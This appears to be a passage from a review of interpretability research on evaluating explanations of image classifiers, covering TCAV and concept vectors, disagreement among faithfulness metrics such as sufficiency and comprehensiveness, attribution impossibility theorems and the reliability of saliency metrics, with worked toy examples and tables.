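Even a correct explanation can mislead if readers apply it wrongly. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 people on Mechanical Turk ten pictures each. Some saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those present. The interface added up the weights for four possible scenes, and the participants chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts. For concept lists, the table shows the accuracy of choosing the scene with the highest total.

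| Explanation | Concepts present that people noticed | Network's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The study used only pictures for which the true concept labels gave the network's answer, so people scored below 100% only because they ticked some boxes incorrectly. They were barely more accurate with the concept lists than with the example pictures, and they took longer.

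Of the participants, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. That limit is based mostly on preference, since accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and nobody did the task with 64. But existing explanations draw on far more concepts, up to the 1,197 in Broden.

### Layers and positions

A stable score may also depend on which layer the analyst chose. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues found that "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no clear influence in earlier ones. The CAVs recognised striped pictures with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested, so their accuracy could not be used to decide which layer's result to trust.

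Concept activation vectors (CAVs) in two different layers generally can't be equivalent. Suppose the step between the layers replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the next layer's value by 1, but adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by only 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 doesn't change it. No single change to the next layer's value can therefore match the effect of adding 1 in all three cases.

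To measure how often layers disagree, they calculated

$$\big|\,2\,(p - 0.5)\,\big|,$$

where $p$ is the share of layers in which a concept scores higher than random CAVs do. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.868 for 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes. Even splits were rare, at 2.1%, but 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

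A concept's position in the example pictures can cause a stable false negative. In one experiment, a network recognised striped triangles only on the left of the picture. CAVs from pictures with stripes on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, but those from pictures with stripes on the right often showed no significant effect. An analyst whose examples all had stripes on the right could repeatedly conclude that stripes didn't matter.

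Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense, and mapping how large a CAV's entries are at each position in the image.

Nicolson and colleagues tried these checks on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The TCAV scores for many medical concepts agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. But the medical CAVs were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negative examples were pictures in which doctors had marked the feature as absent, but concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, perhaps because the two shared their negative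 examples. The researchers conclude that neither set of medical CAVs gave meaningful scores, even though the scores were consistent and plausible.

### Different explanations that are both right

An explanation can also change without being wrong. Suppose a network's zebra logit is the larger of two amounts, stripes and mane. In close-ups the stripes amount is larger, so the gradient with respect to (stripes, mane) is $(1,0)$. In distant shots the stripes blur and the mane amount is larger, so the gradient is $(0,1)$. The correct CAV for stripes is $(1,0)$, so the TCAV score is the share of close-ups. An analyst whose zebra pictures are 90% close-ups gets 0.9, another with 30% gets 0.3, and both are right about their own pictures.

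The disagreement between layers may be similar. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that each layer represents a different part of the concept, so each score may correctly measure something different. Some of the neurons with two names could likewise respond to two things. But Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the name from one dataset usually scored below NetDissect's threshold in the other, which makes this unlikely for most of them.

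Separately trained networks can really differ. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, 2025) compared four vision transformers and found that they shared some concepts, but that each organised its concepts in its own way. These networks had been trained in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much two retrained copies of one network would differ.

A change in an explanation's score reveals an error only if the network, layer, class pictures and concept pictures all stayed the same. Repeated runs also show how much variation to expect by chance. If a new probe dataset changes the score by much more than that, the choice of pictures matters.

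### Tests that would expose the grass

The table applies several tests to the grass example.

| Test | Result | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the random pictures | The score is 1.0 again | No |
| Compare with a CAV for "grass" | Cosine similarity of 0.71 | It raises suspicion |
| Score stripes without grass, then grass without stripes | The CAV gives 0.71 to both | Yes, the CAV mixes the two |
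| Use striped shirts and wallpaper as concept pictures | The CAV is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 0 | Yes |
| Edit the stripes out of zebra pictures | The zebra logit stays the same | Yes |

Most of these tests require the analyst to suspect that the grass matters or to find suitable pictures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also suggests using pictures that differ only in the concept, such as a picture of a dog and the same picture with a cat in the dog's place.

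Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues offer a way to find cues that nobody suspects. They multiply each entry of an activation by the matching entry of the CAV, add up the products at each position in the picture, and show the result as a heatmap. For "building", the map often highlighted an upper corner of the picture. They think the CAV may have relied on the sky as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors, a cue that their other visualisations did not easily reveal. They also propose scoring CAVs on hard examples, on how well their maps match the outline of the concept, and on whether they withstand changes to the picture.

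Pictures that score high on a CAV without showing its concept can help correct it. In the grass example, these would be meadows without stripes, and a CAV trained on them would be $(0,1)$. Subtracting the original CAV's component in this direction leaves $(0.71,\ 0)$, which points along the stripes and has zero sensitivity. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for "car" and found that the road and vegetation became much less prominent in the generated pictures.

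The correction can remove too much if the misleading pictures contain something close to the concept. Suppose they show fences in fields, and their CAV is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Subtracting the component along it leaves a CAV that points along $(0.8,\ -0.6)$. The sensitivity is now −0.6 on every zebra picture and the TCAV score is 0 in every run, so the analyst would report that stripes count against "zebra".

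## Whether the tests measure one thing

Tests of explanations can disagree. Colin and colleagues, for example, found that deletion scores hardly predicted whether a heatmap helped people. The tests may be imprecise measures of the same thing, in which case better tests will converge on whether an explanation is correct. Or they may measure different things, as a thermometer and a barometer do, and improving them won't make them agree. In that case "correct" covers several facts about a network, and an explanation can be right about one and wrong about another.

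### Enough for the prediction, or needed for it

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores that Shi and colleagues used on their bottleneck, can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Let $s(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives its predicted class for the picture $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation names. In terms of the score lost, the definitions are

$$\text{sufficiency loss} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

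Here $x^{R}$ is the picture with only the named features, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the picture without them. A good explanation has low sufficiency loss and high comprehensiveness.

Suppose a zebra classifier's score depends on flank stripes, leg stripes and the mane. Stripes on the flank, the legs or both add a total of 0.6, and the mane adds 0.4, so an ordinary zebra scores 1.0.

| Explanation | Score with only these features | Sufficiency loss | Score without them | Comprehensiveness |
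|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank stripes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mane | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Flank and leg stripes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Flank stripes and mane | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

"Flank stripes" scores better than "mane" on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Longer explanations don't remove the conflict, since the two scores also rank the last two rows differently. Naming all three features gets the best possible result on both, but doesn't show which ones matter most.

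We know this classifier's rule exactly, so measurement error can't explain why the two tests rank the features differently. Flank stripes alone produce a higher score than the mane alone, but removing the mane lowers the score more than removing the flank stripes does.

### The choices inside a criterion

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two criteria *rank-non-equivalent* if they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. They prove that this holds for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion, *infidelity*, which applies to explanations that give every feature a number. Infidelity is the average squared error when those numbers are used to predict how far the score will fall when the features change.

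Their proof uses a model with four on-or-off features and a top score of 20. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treat the two features with the largest numbers as the named ones.

| Numbers for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency loss (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

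A different explanation does best on each criterion. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of switching off any single feature, yet its top two features alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20.

Two criteria are rank-non-equivalent if they conflict in even one case, so they could still agree about nearly every real picture. How often they conflict in practice has to be measured.

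Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices that every criterion makes. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which it tests the model. The *assessment* is the rule for what response counts in the explanation's favour, and the *aggregation* combines the results into one number. For an explanation $e$,

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big],$$

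where $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form, including the five below.

| Criterion | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | A large drop in the score | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | A score that stays high | One comparison |
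| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs with more and more of the top-ranked regions scrambled | Large drops | Average |
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | Drops that match the predicted ones | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Larger drops for sets with larger attributions | Correlation |

Criteria might disagree because researchers have conflicting ideas of faithfulness, because they share an idea but specify its details differently, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that differences in the details explain most of the disagreement. Their formula reproduces each criterion's rankings exactly, so the criteria define different quantities and don't just estimate the same one with different accuracy. But all eight check a claim about the model against the model's own scores,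 which suggests a shared idea of faithfulness.

They also argue that we should expect this. We can only judge whether a claim is accurate if we know what it is, and "flank stripes" isn't yet a claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on the stripes, or that the stripes alone would be enough to produce it. Faithfulness is therefore incompletely specified until we know how people use the explanation.

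The argument against measurement error seems sound for these criteria. The argument that researchers share one idea of faithfulness is weaker, because the formula covers only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the network, and would exclude a test of whether the network uses the named concepts in its internal computation, which is closer to what Rudin wants from a classifier. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could define faithfulness that way. They limit their conclusion to feature attributions and sets of selected features, and suggest only that a similar analysis may extend to other kinds of explanation.

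Concept explanations seem to have the same gap. Suppose a zebra logit rises one-for-one with the amount of stripes until the amount reaches 1, then stays flat, and every zebra picture has an amount of 2. A small step along the CAV doesn't change the logit, so the TCAV score is 0. Deleting the stripes lowers the logit by 1. Both results are correct, but an analyst who summarised them as "stripes don't matter" and "stripes matter" would seem to have found a contradiction.

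### How far a purpose settles the choice

Shanklin and colleagues tried their proposal on the letters US lenders must send when they refuse credit. These letters must state the lender's "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Shapley values divide a score difference among factors by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change.

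The letter explains why the lender refused the application and should help the applicant see what fell short, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with somebody who would only just qualify. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this comparison, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

The purpose of an explanation doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the credit history and the heavy use, so a letter that gives the two largest factors as reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the heavy use alone would lower the score by 4. If the record of heavy use were a mistake, the letter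 would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always solve the problem. If either of two factors is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both would get zero, like the flank and leg stripes.

So even a statute with an official commentary leaves part of the criterion open. Knowing what an image explanation is for can still rule out some tests. An engineer who wants to know whether removing a hospital tag from an image would change the classifier's diagnosis needs a test like comprehensiveness. She needs one like sufficiency if she wants to know whether the tag alone could produce the diagnosis.

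### What an attribution can't tell

In 2022, mathematicians and computer scientists proved that a popular kind of explanation can't answer a question people often ask of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that give every feature a number and have two properties. A method is *complete* if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs:

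$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X),$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the number for feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

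The question is how the output responds when one feature changes by at most $\delta$, for example, whether it rises or falls. The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some baseline inputs lie outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

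Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of beating a random guess. If $p$ is the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and $q$ is the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one, then $p + q \le 1$, and a coin toss already reaches that limit with $p = q = 0.5$.

A model with one feature, the amount of stripes $z$, shows why. The baseline has $z = 0$ and the picture has $z = 1$.

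| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution to stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| $2z$ up to 0.5, then flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2z$ up to 0.75, then $3 - 2z$ | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The attribution is right about all three models, because each scores the picture 1 higher than a picture without stripes. But slightly more stripes would raise one model's output, leave another's unchanged and lower the third's. The plain gradient distinguishes the three, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always works for this kind of question when the change is small enough. It can fail for larger changes.

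The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing a pixel's value raised the output more than decreasing it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did little better than chance. On tabular data with few columns, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The results support the theory, but few people want to know about a single pixel, and the experiment didn't test concepts. The theorem doesn't cover TCAV scores either, because they don't add up to the output.

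Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then putting it to the model directly. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature. If we try $n$ random values of one feature within $\delta$ of its present value, we detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five tries give a 92% chance. For ten features at once, the same approach takes roughly 20,000 tries, so it quickly becomes impractical.

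*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) at once. These properties conflict because equally good networks can rely on different features, so the result doesn't show that there are several right answers about one network.

### How consistently the metrics score

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) measured how often such conflicts occur. They borrowed their methods from psychology, where researchers distrust a personality test that gives the same person a different score every week. A metric must be reliable to be a good measure of anything, but a reliable metric may still be wrong, just as a stable explanation may be.

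The study used one network, trained on CIFAR-10, and 10,000 test pictures. It scored maps from four saliency methods and from an edge detector that did not use the network. One metric deleted pixels starting with the most relevant, and another started with the least relevant. A third metric correlated each pixel's relevance with the effect of changing that pixel alone. To delete a pixel, the study replaced it with either the average colour or a random one.

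They first asked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every picture. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ measures this as $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between pictures and $D_e$ is the disagreement that random rankings would produce. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Metric | $\alpha$ with the average colour | $\alpha$ with random colours |
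|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Even the best value falls well short, and it drops to 0.37 without the edge detector. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) similarly treats a metric as ideal if it ranks the methods identically on all pictures. This seems too strict as a test of the metric, since a method may really work better on frogs than on ships, though identical rankings would make choosing a method easier. A low $\alpha$ does show that the average ranking is a poor guide to how the methods will rank on the next picture.

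The reversal in the rankings is harder to excuse. When deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient × input was the best method if the most relevant pixels were deleted first and the worst if the least relevant were deleted first. In the second case, the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge-like map gives low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. These areas may indeed not matter, but the edge detector's map is not derived from the network.

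Finally, they asked whether maps that do well on one metric do well on another.

| Correlation between | Gradient size | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Most relevant first with average and with random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

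The correlation of 0.77 in the middle row means that the two metrics tend to contradict each other, because it is calculated on the raw scores, and a *low* score is good when the least relevant pixels are replaced first. One possible cause is that some pictures lose their class score quickly no matter which pixels are replaced.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network don't establish a general rule. They advise developers to use several metrics, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that developers should report where the metrics disagree. This is sensible advice, but readers still won't know which metric to follow.

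### The case for plain error

Someone who believes that there is one right answer can reply that much of this disagreement is noise. Noisy measures correlate poorly even if they measure the same thing. In classical measurement theory,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are 0.6, the observed correlation can't exceed 0.6 even when the true one is 1. Tomsett and colleagues estimated the single-pixel metric from only 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture, so some of its low correlations may be due to sampling.

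The choice of replacement colour is another likely source of error. Average and random colours are both meant to erase a pixel, and few users of an explanation would have reason to care which one the analyst chose. Yet when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input scored best with the average colour, and SHAP scored best with random colours. Shanklin and colleagues also accept that the choice of replacement may sometimes be a measurement problem.

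Some tests also fail whatever the explanation is used for. In Kumar and Ahuja's check, for instance, ConceptSHAP's surrogate rated random concepts above the network's own weights, which no use of an explanation would justify. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, propose two minimal requirements for any metric. Its scores should barely change after a small disturbance that leaves the prediction the same, which rules out a metric that returns random numbers. They should also change clearly after a disruptive one, such as randomising the model, which rules out a metric that gives every explanation 0.5.

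Hedström and colleagues concede that these requirements test only reliability, not whether a metric measures what it should. In their example with a digit classifier, the plain gradient was the best of three methods on one faithfulness metric and the worst on another.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to supply the ground truth. They trained decision trees, which classify a picture through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels, on two sets of 52,000 artificial pictures. The explanation for each picture consisted of the pixels the tree had used, weighted by how well each question separated the training data. Because the tree had used those pixels, they expected the metrics to give the explanations perfect scores. The best of the four metrics was 30% off, and they concluded that current metrics are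 not reliable enough for real use. Miró-Nicolau also led the 2026 work on synthetic benchmarks.

How strong this evidence of error is depends on what a perfect explanation is. Suppose a tree tests whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, and the pixel's value is 0.1. A metric that paints the pixel black will detect no effect, even though the tree used the pixel, because the tree takes the same branch as before. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count any deviation as an error in the metric, but some of it may come from this difference between using a pixel and depending on its exact value.

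### Agreement after removing the noise

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, come closest to separating noise from real differences, though they studied language models. They sampled 100 concepts from single neurons and 100 from a sparse autoencoder, and measured the faithfulness of each concept in several ways. One kind of measure takes a tiny step along the concept's direction, as TCAV does. The other removes the concept from the activation $h$ by subtracting its component along the direction $v$:

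$$h' = h - \frac{v^{\mathsf T} h}{v^{\mathsf T} v}\, v .$$

The measures also differ in what they record afterwards, such as the change in one word's logit or in the training loss. Li and colleagues first checked whether each measure gave consistent results on different batches of text, and required a consistency of at least 0.9. They dropped the measure that combined the tiny step with the training loss because it fell below this threshold.

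The remaining faithfulness measures had an average rank correlation of around 0.5. If there are no ties, two measures on average put 75% of the pairs of concepts in the same order. Noise between batches can't account for much of the disagreement on the other 25%, because the noisy measure had already been removed. The faithfulness measures do have something in common, since their correlations with measures of whether people could understand a concept were only 0 to 0.3.

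Measures agreed more when they altered the activation in the same way or recorded the same kind of change. Shanklin and colleagues would expect this, since such measures share a method of comparison or assessment. But two measures that delete a concept in the same way also share any fault in the deletion, which would make them agree for the wrong reason.
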